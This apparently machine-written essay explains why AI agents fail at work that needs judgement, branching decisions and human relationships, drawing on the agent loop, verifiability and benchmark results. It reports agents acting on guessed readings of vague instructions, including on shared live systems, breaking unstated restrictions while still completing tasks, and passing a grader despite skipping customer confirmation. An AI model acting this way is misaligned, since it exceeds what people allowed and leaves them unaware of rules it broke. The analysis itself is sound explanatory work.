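# Why AI agents fail at work that depends on judgement, branching decisions and human relationships

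## What agents do, and which kinds of work are meant

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like open a file, search the web or issue a payment. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and prepare reports, and individuals use them to sort email or plan trips. Agents do best where somebody can state the goal exactly and a program can check the result, as with code that has to pass its tests. They do worse at work that depends on judgement, branches according to what turns up along the way, or succeeds only if particular people stay willing to cooperate. This is partly because of how agents operate and partly because it is hard to tell whether such work is good.

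### The agent loop and the harness

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI. Other agents follow much the same steps:

1. A person gives an instruction.
2. The software around the model, known as the harness, builds a prompt from that instruction, adding standing rules, descriptions of the available tools and facts about the surroundings, such as the current folder. All this text is the model's context.
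3. The model produces either a request to use a tool or a message to the person.
4. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
5. The model receives the longer prompt and chooses again. A single job can take hundreds of such rounds.
6. When the model produces a message with no tool request, the loop stops. The message usually reports the finished work, though it may also be a question.

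*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) includes a small task that shows the loop correcting a mistake. The agent is told to create two empty files in a folder, but not that the folder doesn't exist. An agent that tries to write the first file straight away gets an error message, creates the folder and tries again, within a limit of 20 rounds. It can recover because the computer returns an error, whereas a customer who receives a tactless reply may not respond.

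During a run, the model can use only its training and its context. The context has a maximum length, and when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. A fact about a customer can therefore be missing because no tool call fetched it or because the shortened history left it out. The loop ends with the agent's closing message, whether or not that message is accurate. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

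Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all for programming, and identified seven parts: the loop, the link to the model, the tools, the memory, the permission rules, the coordination of several agents, and the means of adding new abilities. The smallest harness has about 100 lines of code. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the state of the work is stored and when the run may stop. Updating any of these can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes for coding agents.

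*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness matters by testing 18 models on 100 everyday tasks in each of five harnesses. The median gap between the best and worst model in the same harness was 47.9 percentage points, while the median gap between the best and worst harness for the same model was 8.3. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gap between harnesses was larger, at 9.6 points compared with 7.9 between models. Selecting the top scorers almost guarantees a smaller gap between models, so this reversal is weak evidence about strong models in general. It does mean that a failure rate describes a model and harness together.

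### A late refund

Most of what follows uses one invented example. An online kitchenware shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A woman who has bought from the shop for eleven years asks for a refund on a $240 espresso machine 44 days after it was delivered.

The returns policy allows 30 days, or 90 if the machine is faulty. Members of the loyalty scheme get 60 days, but as store credit. A written promise from staff overrides all of these limits, and any refund above $200 needs a supervisor's approval. The manager has left a note on the customer's record: "Good customer, be flexible where it makes sense." In a chat three weeks earlier, a member of staff told her she could send the machine back after she had moved house. The chat is based on an example in a trade blog post, *AI Agents Still Need Human Judgment* (Smith, 2026), in which an agent correctly finds that a refund falls outside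 the window but overlooks a promise from an earlier conversation.

The agent has to apply the policy, work out what the manager meant, write a reply and try to keep the customer. Each task is difficult for a different reason.

This work is **branching** because the right next step depends on conditions the agent finds along the way. Here they are whether the machine is faulty, whether the customer is a member, whether anyone promised her anything, and whether the sum exceeds $200. These four yes-or-no conditions make sixteen combinations, and nothing in the policy shows that the decisive fact, the promise, is in an old chat log. An agent that stops at the loyalty rule will cite the policy accurately but wrongly offer store credit. The correct steps are to find the promise, choose a cash refund and then go to the supervisor.

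An instruction is underspecified when it is ambiguous or omits something needed to do what the person wants. For example, the manager's instruction to "be flexible where it makes sense" might mean waiving the return deadline, paying the postage, or only taking a friendly tone. The manager probably had something in mind, and a few past cases showing what the manager approved would narrow it down, but the record contains none.

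**Taste.** An agent can make the right decision and still write a poor reply to the customer, one that opens with the rule they broke, apologises four times, or reads like every other company letter. Writing the reply is judgement-heavy work, in which several options are defensible and some are plainly better than others, but there is no agreed test for which is best. Data analysis can also be judgement-heavy. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) finds that questions about what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence often have more than one reasonable answer, and that the choice depends on the experience and values of whoever makes it.

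**Relationship-dependent work** is work whose success depends on the trust, consent or continued cooperation of particular people. For example, a shop that refunds a customer also wants her to come back. She may not, even if the full refund arrives on time. Her decision depends on whether she feels the shop kept its word and on her past dealings with it, which the agent may know only in part.

The four affect one another. How the agent reads the manager's note affects which branch it takes, and the tone of the reply affects whether a customer of eleven years sees a correct decision as a kindness or a grudging concession.

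### Hard to do, hard to specify, hard to check

People often call work of this kind simply "hard" for AI, which runs together three properties that come apart.

| Task | Hard to do? | Hard to specify? | Hard to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem in a formal language | Often extremely | No | No: a program checks every step |
| Write a condolence letter | No, it is short | Partly: the writer must know the people | Yes |
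| "Book the usual table for Friday" | No | Yes, until someone says which table | No, after that |
| Write a program with no security holes | It varies | No | Yes: it can take a full audit |

A mathematical proof may take years to find, but checking it in a formal language is mechanical, and, as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it, "a proof checker cannot be flattered". There is no such checker for a condolence letter, even though one takes only ten minutes to write. The reader can tell whether the letter consoles, but will rarely send back corrections.

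Checking work is not always easier than doing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares language models as solvers and as checkers, and finds a large advantage for checking on puzzles such as Sudoku, where scanning the rows and columns reveals a mistake. Checking the answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Parts of the refund case resemble factual questions. To confirm that nobody promised the customer anything, a supervisor has to search the same old chats that the agent should have searched.

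The difference between a gap in the instruction and the lack of a single right answer has a mathematical form in Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. Let X be what the model receives and Y the output the person wants. H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y at the start, and I(X;Y) the part of that uncertainty which X removes. The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is then a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, however large. What remains splits in two:

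1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The first term, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but was not provided, such as what the manager meant by "flexible", and asking or searching can reduce it to zero. The second, δᵤ, comes from questions with no settled answer, such as which of two good replies is better, and more context cannot remove it. Majumdar puts code with an ambiguous specification in the first group and creative writing in the second.

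The division is useful, but it leaves out how much effort checking takes. On Majumdar's scheme, code with a complete specification counts as fully verifiable, yet *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives secure code as its example of something fairly easy to write and very hard to check. An answer can also be definite but impossible to check. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on economics, contrasts tomorrow's rain, which an insurance contract can refer to, with a person's discouragement, which it cannot. Like discouragement, a customer's trust in the shop is real, but no instrument can measure it.

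Work that is hard to specify may still be safe to hand over if the result is easy to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats specifying and verifying as separate costs and argues that the cost of verifying is the one that matters for safety, since people can use a protein structure or a proof without knowing how the machine reached it. The refund reply is difficult to hand over because it is hard both to specify and to check.

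### Marking the work

A task is verifiable if its result can be marked right or wrong by a program or against a known answer. Customer service seems poorly suited to such checks, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) shows what it takes to make it verifiable. The test gives an agent a shop's database, tools and a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she asks for both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The researchers ran trials and rewrote the customers' scripts until each allowed only one outcome.

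The script also describes that customer as sad and in debt. Her mood doesn't affect the mark, so a brusque agent scores the same as a considerate one. The mark also doesn't cover the whole policy. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the rules, and still pass. They made marking fast and objective by removing ambiguity from the task and not scoring the agent's relationship with the customer.

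Automatic marks are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader need not be able to do the task itself. In an exercise from *RLVE* (2025), a program picks a function, gives the model its derivative to integrate, and compares the answer with the original function. Marks like this are easy to produce, which is one reason to expect training to favour checkable work.

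For open-ended work, a person or a model grades the result against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Ninety of the 100 tasks in ShellBench have one. Each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false, and the agent passes only if it meets them all, so the outcome depends heavily on which criteria are listed. One task asks for a restaurant that suits a whole group, chosen from conflicting records, and for the names of the files that settled budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed; 518 failed only because they did not name the required files. Most of those 518 answers would have satisfied the diners, though they might not have satisfied someone who had to defend the choice.

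An AI judge is a language model that grades the work of another model, often against a rubric. The judge in ShellBench agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of 278 individual criteria. Koc and colleagues did not compare verdicts on whole tasks, where one wrong criterion can change the result.

The guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* combines these methods in a sample test about a refund for a frustrated customer. Programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket within ten turns. An AI judge assesses softer criteria, including "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration". The test does not check whether the customer ever orders again. The guide also advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test task. That is sound advice for building tests, but it excludes much judgement-heavy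 work, because two competent managers can disagree about what the espresso customer deserves.

Any of these marks can be averaged over many attempts, but the average doesn't show whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in every one of k attempts. For example, two agents might each try 30 tasks three times. The first succeeds once on every task, while the second succeeds all three times on ten tasks and never on the other twenty. Both succeed in 30 of 90 tries, or 33%, but on pass^3 the first scores zero and the second 33%. A user can learn which ten tasks to give the second agent, but can't safely leave any task to the first.

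In general, if an agent succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of n. This estimate is the fraction of those picks that contain only successes, and pass^k is its average over all tasks. A similarly named measure, pass@k, requires at least one success in k tries, and the first agent scores 100% on it. That measure suits programming, where someone can run the tests and keep whichever version works, but not customer service, where the customer gets only one reply.

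If every task were equally hard, pass^3 would be the single-try rate cubed, so a 75% rate would fall to about 42%. Real tasks vary in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the top model in ShellBench, passed 62.5% of single attempts. Cubing that rate gives 24%, but the model passed all three attempts in 48.8% of cases. It passed at least once in 75.1%, so about a quarter of cases succeeded only some of the time and another quarter never did. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency as pass^3 divided by the single-try rate. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra scores 0.78, and the average across all pairs of model and harness in ShellBench is 0.62. The cases that succeed only some of the time could mislead a shop with a refund desk, because a good result in a trial run is weak evidence of how the next customer's case will go.

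## How often agents fail at everyday and professional work

At the end of 2026, the best agents fail about a third of realistic everyday tasks and more than half of a set of professional tasks. The best agent of mid-2026 failed more than 95% of whole freelance projects. The tests differ in what the agent receives, what it has to produce and how strictly the work is marked. Poor judgement explains only part of the failure rate in each test.

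### Everyday tasks in cluttered folders

The tasks in ShellBench imitate requests that people send to personal assistants. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, reports that the median request is 43 words long and the median workspace has 188 files, including emails, calendar exports, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. Most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record, two similar-looking accounts or a malicious instruction. Ninety of the tasks have 721 criteria in total, about eight each.

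The test covered 12 models when it launched on 24 November. By 4 December, Koc and colleagues had extended it to 19 models and 84,600 attempts, of which 42.9% passed. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts on average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, and OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. These averages combine three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons as it works. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at the lowest setting and 66.4% at the highest, where it reached 70% in its best harness.

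Koc and colleagues classify 381 of the criteria as safety criteria, where failures would matter more to the person relying on the work. Agents failed at least one of these in 17.1% of attempts. Faisal (2026) reported in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that the share was 15.7% at launch. Four of the seven models added since fail more than 23% of the time. Even among attempts that met every correctness criterion, one in nine failed on safety.

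Two tasks illustrate these failures. In one about freight charges, 340 of 846 attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of June charges with May's. In the other, the agent had to write a plan for a day when a child needed collecting from school, and 646 of 846 attempts failed to cover the pickup properly. An agent could fail by simply leaving the pickup out. The workspace is simulated, so these failures caused no real harm, and the rubric doesn't weigh how bad each would have been.

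The safety figure also depends on an AI judge that is less reliable on safety than its overall agreement with people suggests. Human annotators rechecked 17 of its fail verdicts on safety and confirmed ten. They also rechecked 84 pass verdicts on safety and rejected three. A typical attempt receives about four safety verdicts, so missed failures could add up. The true rate might therefore be higher or lower than 17.1%, and 17 rechecked fail verdicts are too few to correct it.

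### Professional tasks with a known answer

*Agents' Last Exam* tests longer and more specialised work in 55 fields, from finance to the life sciences. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built it at the University of California, Berkeley, with more than 250 industry experts. Every task has a verifiable outcome. An agent might lay out a circuit board from a schematic, or compute legal fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules.

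According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the experts contributed 1,490 assignments that would take a person hours to weeks. The best system in the first results, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 26.2%. On the hardest tier, systems completed an average of 2.6%. Codex completed 8.6% of that tier, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completed none of it with Claude Opus 4.7. Spending more did not reliably help. One configuration used $630 of computing and passed 2.9%.

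Later scores are higher, but the tasks have changed too. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard on 122 public tasks, with 45.9%. The change of tasks probably accounts for several points of the rise from 26.2%. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 34.2% of the earlier public set of 147 tasks, archived in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and passes 42.6% of the newer set.

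Comparing models on identical tasks is safer. In the newer set, Moonshot's Kimi K3 passes 35.2% of tasks and its successor, Kimi 3.1 Pro, passes 43.4%, with the same harness and effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 30.3% in Codex, compared with 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. So agents are quickly getting better at this work.

On the hardest tier, however, the average fell from 2.6% in Sun and colleagues' first results to below 1% in their October revision. Because the task pool grows continuously, this drop doesn't mean that agents got worse.

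### Whole projects and single deliverables

The lowest scores come from the Remote Labor Index, which the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built from paid work on freelance platforms such as Upwork. The projects span 23 sectors, including architecture, video editing and jewellery design. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and judge whether a client would pay for the agent's version. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index launched in late 2025 and 4.17% by mid-2026.

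Models did far better on OpenAI's GDPval, from the same months of 2025. Each task requires one deliverable, such as a legal brief, and comes with a description of the work and any reference files. Experienced professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

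The two results are compatible because a freelance project requires more than a single document does. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the Remote Labor Index at Scale AI, told HCAMag that agents have to understand the brief, complete all the parts and then assemble them into a coherent whole. The chance of failure grows with each part. In an invented example, a project has ten parts and an agent does each one acceptably 75% of the time. If the parts are independent, the whole project succeeds in 0.75^10 of cases, or about 6%, although the same agent would score 75% on a test of single parts. Two scores this far apart can therefore reflect the same ability at each step.

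GDPval's written description also leaves the agent less to work out, because somebody has already decided which document the client needs, what it should contain and which files are relevant. In the refund case, this would be like telling the agent that the promise exists, that the customer should get cash and that it only has to write the letter.

A third test, AA-Briefcase from the company Artificial Analysis, supports this reading. It gives models projects that would last several weeks, with the material scattered across thousands of Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports, so the agent again has to find out what matters before it can write anything. The top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model reached half marks.

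Sehwag's forecast that the Remote Labor Index score would not jump rapidly now looks doubtful. It was based on the score having barely moved in six months, when the top entry used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which passes 43.4% of the newer Berkeley tasks. It is unknown how much of that improvement carries over to whole freelance projects, but a plateau among models from early 2026 is weak evidence that scores are still flat in December.

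### Whether low scores mean poor judgement

It is tempting to conclude from such numbers that agents lack judgement. The inference has several gaps.

Agents score badly on plenty of work that needs little judgement. Among the other tests that Snorkel AI lists, the best agent passes 16.6% on code changes across several files and 15.8% on building financial models in spreadsheets. The best agent passes 46% on legal workflows and 30.5% on insurance decisions from incomplete evidence, which seems to call for judgement. If low scores measured a lack of judgement, code would need more of it than law. The scores mostly reflect how hard the designers made each test, and designers have little reason to publish a test that agents already pass.

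*Agents' Last Exam* can't directly support the inference either, because its grades don't separate failures of judgement from other errors. Sun and colleagues included only tasks with verifiable outcomes, and programs grade the results against hidden reference answers. An agent may still need judgement to reach the right answer, for instance to choose which of two conflicting documents to trust. But a wrong total in a fee calculation may equally come from an arithmetic mistake or a misread table.

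**Strict grading** explains much of the failure rate. Snorkel AI reports that Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of tasks but had an average score of 77.4% with partial credit. If a full pass earns full marks, the passed tasks contributed 45.9 points and the other 31.5 came from the 54.1% it failed, so it earned about 58% of the marks on the average failed task. The same calculation gives 26% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models fail less often, and when they do fail, they have usually completed more of the work.

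ShellBench grading is also all-or-nothing. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each of a task's eight criteria 94% of the time would pass about 61% of tasks, close to the score of the best models. All-or-nothing grading is right when one error ruins the product, as in Sehwag's example of a beautifully designed window with the wrong dimensions, which no client will pay for however many other criteria it meets. The grading is misleading when a supervisor could fix the error in a minute.

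Most attempts at the restaurant task in ShellBench failed only because they did not name the files behind the choice, which is a repairable kind of failure. The request had asked for those files, so agents that left them out had failed to follow an instruction. They had already done the part that took judgement by weighing the conflicting records and choosing. Koc counts 87 criteria of this type across 77 of the 100 tasks.

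**Missing files and tool faults** have little effect on average but a large effect in particular cases. Only 940 attempts, about 2% of all failures, failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. But these attempts were clustered. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion in 18.9% of its attempts in the Claude Code harness and in none in the harness called Pi. Its pass rate was 38.1% in Claude Code and 56% in Pi, so testing it only in Claude Code would have made it look much worse at everyday tasks than it is. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether an individual failure came from the agent, the harness or the computers they ran on.

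Chance and effort also explain some failures. About a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures on ShellBench were on cases it passed on another try with the same harness and effort setting. The agent can handle these cases, but not reliably. Some of the variation may instead come from the AI judge, which marked each attempt only once.

Extra reasoning prevents some of the remaining failures. Eighteen of the 19 models did better at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%. A few models, though not Claude Sonnet 5.5, don't reason at all at their lowest setting, so their gains partly come from turning reasoning on. A user who runs an agent at a low effort setting may therefore mistake too little computation for poor judgement.

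Some of the failures that remain after these deductions do look like poor judgement. The clearest example is the school pickup. The workspace included the information that a child needed collecting at 3:45, and a thoughtful assistant planning the parent's afternoon would have noticed this and seen that it mattered more than a work call. Five of the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often on the public tasks are ones an agent can fail by saying nothing. The Decoder describes a similar pattern in AA-Briefcase, where weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but overlook details that emerge only from several sources together.

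Even here, the cause is hard to identify. An agent may leave out the pickup because it never opened the calendar, because it read the calendar but forgot it 40 steps later, or because it saw the clash and gave it too little weight. Only the last is clearly a failure of judgement. All three get the same mark under the rubric, so telling them apart requires the transcript of the run.

The Remote Labor Index offers some evidence that agents don't generally lack taste. In image tasks such as logo design, evaluators sometimes preferred the agent's work to the professional's, despite the low overall pass rate. Sehwag attributes this partly to the subjectivity of such work, since models trained on enormous numbers of images can produce polished results that sway evaluators. The agents did worse on complex projects with detailed specifications, where a result can look good and still be wrong.

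The tests differ in how far their results let a reader sort out these causes:

| Test | What the agent hands over | Best result | What the results can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | Answers and files for everyday requests | 66.4%, at highest effort | Which criterion failed, safety from correctness, and empty deliveries; not agent faults from harness faults |
| *Agents' Last Exam* v1.1 | Professional work with a reference answer | 45.9% | Near misses from complete failures, through partial credit |
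| AA-Briefcase | Work drawn from a project of several weeks | 3% | Obvious requirements from buried ones |
| GDPval | One well-described document | Just under half, in 2025 | Better work from worse; not usable from unusable |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | 4.17%, in mid-2026 | Nothing from the score alone; it takes the evaluators' reasons |

None of the five tests isolates judgement. That requires a test that varies one difficulty and keeps the others constant. HiL-Bench does this for asking about missing information, CXBench for conditional steps, and OptionWorld for dealing with people.

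### What people hand over in practice

In all five tests, the agent is given a complete job, while people who use agents at work often keep part of the job for themselves. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and found that people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. For example, a programmer might decide to add a new returns page to an online shop and choose what customers should be able to do on it, and the agent then writes the code and runs the tests.

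This arrangement resembles GDPval more than the Remote Labor Index. The person who plans the work supplies much of what a freelancer would have to work out from the client's brief, and can correct the agent before a mistake spoils the whole project. Sehwag recommends a similar arrangement to employers and suggests that a 30-minute task might take ten minutes with an agent's help, though that is an illustration, not a measurement.

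The division of labour is weaker evidence of what agents can do. People may keep the planning because agents plan badly. They may also keep it because they know what they want and find it quicker to say so, or because they are responsible for the result. Counting who made which decision doesn't show which reason applies. The division of labour does explain how someone can find an agent useful every day but would never trust it with a whole project.

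## How an agent fills the gaps in an instruction

The instructions for a whole job can usually be read in more than one way. An agent tends to act on the reading its training makes most likely. That reading is often right, but it is wrong when the person wanted something less common or assumed a rule that the agent had no reason to suspect.

### The most likely reading

Suppose a manager attaches a 40-page report on a proposed warehouse and writes "make this report suitable for the board". She might want a two-page summary, the same text in a more formal tone, or a new version built around the decision that the board has to take. If t stands for a possible task and I for the instruction, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task:

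P(t | I) = P(I | t) × P(t) / P(I)

Here P(t) is how common the task is among people who make such requests, and P(I | t) is how likely somebody who wants that task is to choose these words. P(I) only scales the results so that they add up to 1. Somebody who wants any of the three tasks could easily write "suitable for the board", so the result depends mostly on P(t). An agent estimates P(t) from its training, which covers many boards but perhaps not this one. Suppose it puts 60% on the summary, 30% on the formal tone and 10% on the decision paper. It will then probably write a good summary, even if the manager wants the decision paper.

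*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a prompt as evidence that narrows down a hidden task. Training builds an approximation of Bayes' rule into the network, so the model doesn't work through the rule when it answers. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) credits an early version of the idea to Xie and colleagues in 2021. The clearest support comes from artificial problems. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learned numerical problems from two families, and its predictions followed those of Bayes' rule. For office work the rule is a simplified picture, because nobody can calculate the true probabilities for something like a board report.

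It does help explain why agents are inconsistent. An agent that picked readings in the proportions above would choose the same reading twice in a row only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), so the same request could produce a different kind of document the second time.

The formula also ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do, and agents often seem to ignore it too. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of task in running and maintaining software, and changed only the wording of the instruction. When the instruction named one exact object, agents did what the person intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, because the agents picked a plausible candidate from what they found nearby. They acted almost as often when the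 wording placed the same operation on a shared live system, where a mistake would spread (64% of runs, compared with 65.5%). The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or are now dated, so stronger agents may do better.

### Why people leave so much out

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) links vague instructions to the "principle of least effort", a natural tendency in human conversation to save effort by leaving things out. Leaving things out works between colleagues because the listener shares the speaker's situation and can fill in the rest.

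*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents in 205 scenarios, set on a phone, where they must infer requirements that the instruction leaves out. For instance, somebody who tells an agent to make room by deleting old documents presumably still wants to keep current projects and anything that isn't backed up. The agent could always find the relevant facts by looking around the phone, but the best of 16 models met every requirement in just 48.3% of scenarios. The test includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so agents presumably do better on ordinary requests.

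People also share habits of attention that they don't think to mention. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) showed participants two labelled sentences and asked them to label a third, without revealing which feature mattered. For most features, participants could only guess. When the feature was negation, as in "may not be in the film studio", they were right every time, but the models of 2022 did not share this tendency.

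The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. Similarly, the chair of a board may sense at once that a report is evasive, yet struggle to write a rule against evasiveness.

People think of many of their standards only when something breaks them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of AI products start with a short prompt, read the output, and add a rule when it falls short. A rule for a rare situation can therefore stay unwritten until that situation arises. Conversation doesn't easily bring out such standards either. In *From Chat to Interview* (2026), language models that gathered requirements through free conversation scored below 0.01 at uncovering unstated wishes about style, while a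 system with a structured interview guide scored 0.55.

### What examples convey, and how they mislead

Instead of explaining what the board likes, the manager could attach two of last year's board reports. If e₁ and e₂ stand for those reports, then

P(t | I, e₁, e₂) ∝ P(t | I) × P(e₁ | t) × P(e₂ | t)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Both old reports open with the decision and set out costed options. Say the chance that a past report looks like this is 80% if the board wants decision papers, 10% if it wants formal full-length reports and 5% if it wants summaries. The probabilities then shift as follows:

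| What the manager wants | Instruction only | With one past report | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-page summary | 60% | 21% | 2% |
| The same text in a formal tone | 30% | 21% | 4% |
| A paper built around the decision | 10% | 57% | 93% |

The calculation treats the two reports as independent evidence. If the same person wrote both from one template, the second adds little evidence and 93% is too high.

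A past report shows an agent what length, order and tone to use, and how firmly to state an uncertain figure. It can also pass on standards that its author holds but couldn't put into words, while a rule covers only what its writer thought to mention. Models can also follow rules less accurately as a prompt lists more of them. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could drop by 19%.

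However, an example also includes features that don't matter. Suppose board papers vary in 20 incidental ways, such as whether they have a legal annex or a photograph on the cover, and each feature appears in half of them. Two past papers will share about five of these features by chance (20 × 0.25), and the agent can't tell those five from the ones the board insists on. With six papers, the expected number shared by all of them falls to 0.3. More papers don't help if they are all of one kind. If every past paper proposed buying a company, the agent may add a section on takeover risks to a paper about a warehouse.

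Models have been fairly good at this kind of narrowing for years. Tamkin and colleagues gave people and models up to 20 labelled sentences, one after another, and the best model did better than the human participants at working out which feature determined the label. It still did much worse than an ideal reasoner, which answers perfectly once the examples leave only one possibility.

### Which unstated requirements models guess

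Most instructions come without examples, so the agent has to rely on its defaults. Yang and colleagues measured how good these defaults are. They listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, planning trips and describing products), and each prompt stated only half of a task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. This fits the probability account, since most people who want an explanation would welcome a summary, while a requirement for a special case is harder to predict.

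The guesses were also unstable. From one prompt to another, accuracy varied more than twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. When a new model version replaced an old one, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between two releases of GPT-4o in 2024, for instance, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. In the formula, an update changes P(t), and people who relied on the old default get no warning.

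Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. They used a language model to propose most of the requirements, and people then selected the important ones. The exact shares may not hold for current agents. The instability is likely to last longer, because it comes from relying on an unwritten default.

### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on agents with tools. It adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings, setting folder permissions and compiling sales reports, and prepared seven versions of each. One version states everything. In each of the other six, one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context (which sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do or open). Five models in each of four harnesses attempted every version three times,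 for a total of 20,160 runs.

Programs graded each run against the full version of the task, including rules the agent had never seen. Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means it broke no restriction, and success requires both.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
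| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Agents finished almost as many jobs as before but broke a rule in more than three-quarters of them, which a person who looked only at the results would not see. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points and used the most computing, probably because agents searched and compared several possible sources.

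In records from one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent acted on a different reading of the goal than the one intended. It used a tool meant for a different goal in 72.8% of runs when the goal was ambiguous, compared with 4.9% when the instructions were complete.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth when the instructions were incomplete.

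Some of these drops are larger than ordinary vagueness would cause. In one task with the goal missing, the request includes an input file and some forbidden sources but omits the actual goal, a count of the file's lines, which no human could have worked out either. Agents that asked for the missing information got no reply, which also kept completion low. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success by about 15 points on unclear goals but only three on unclear constraints, where agents seldom asked.

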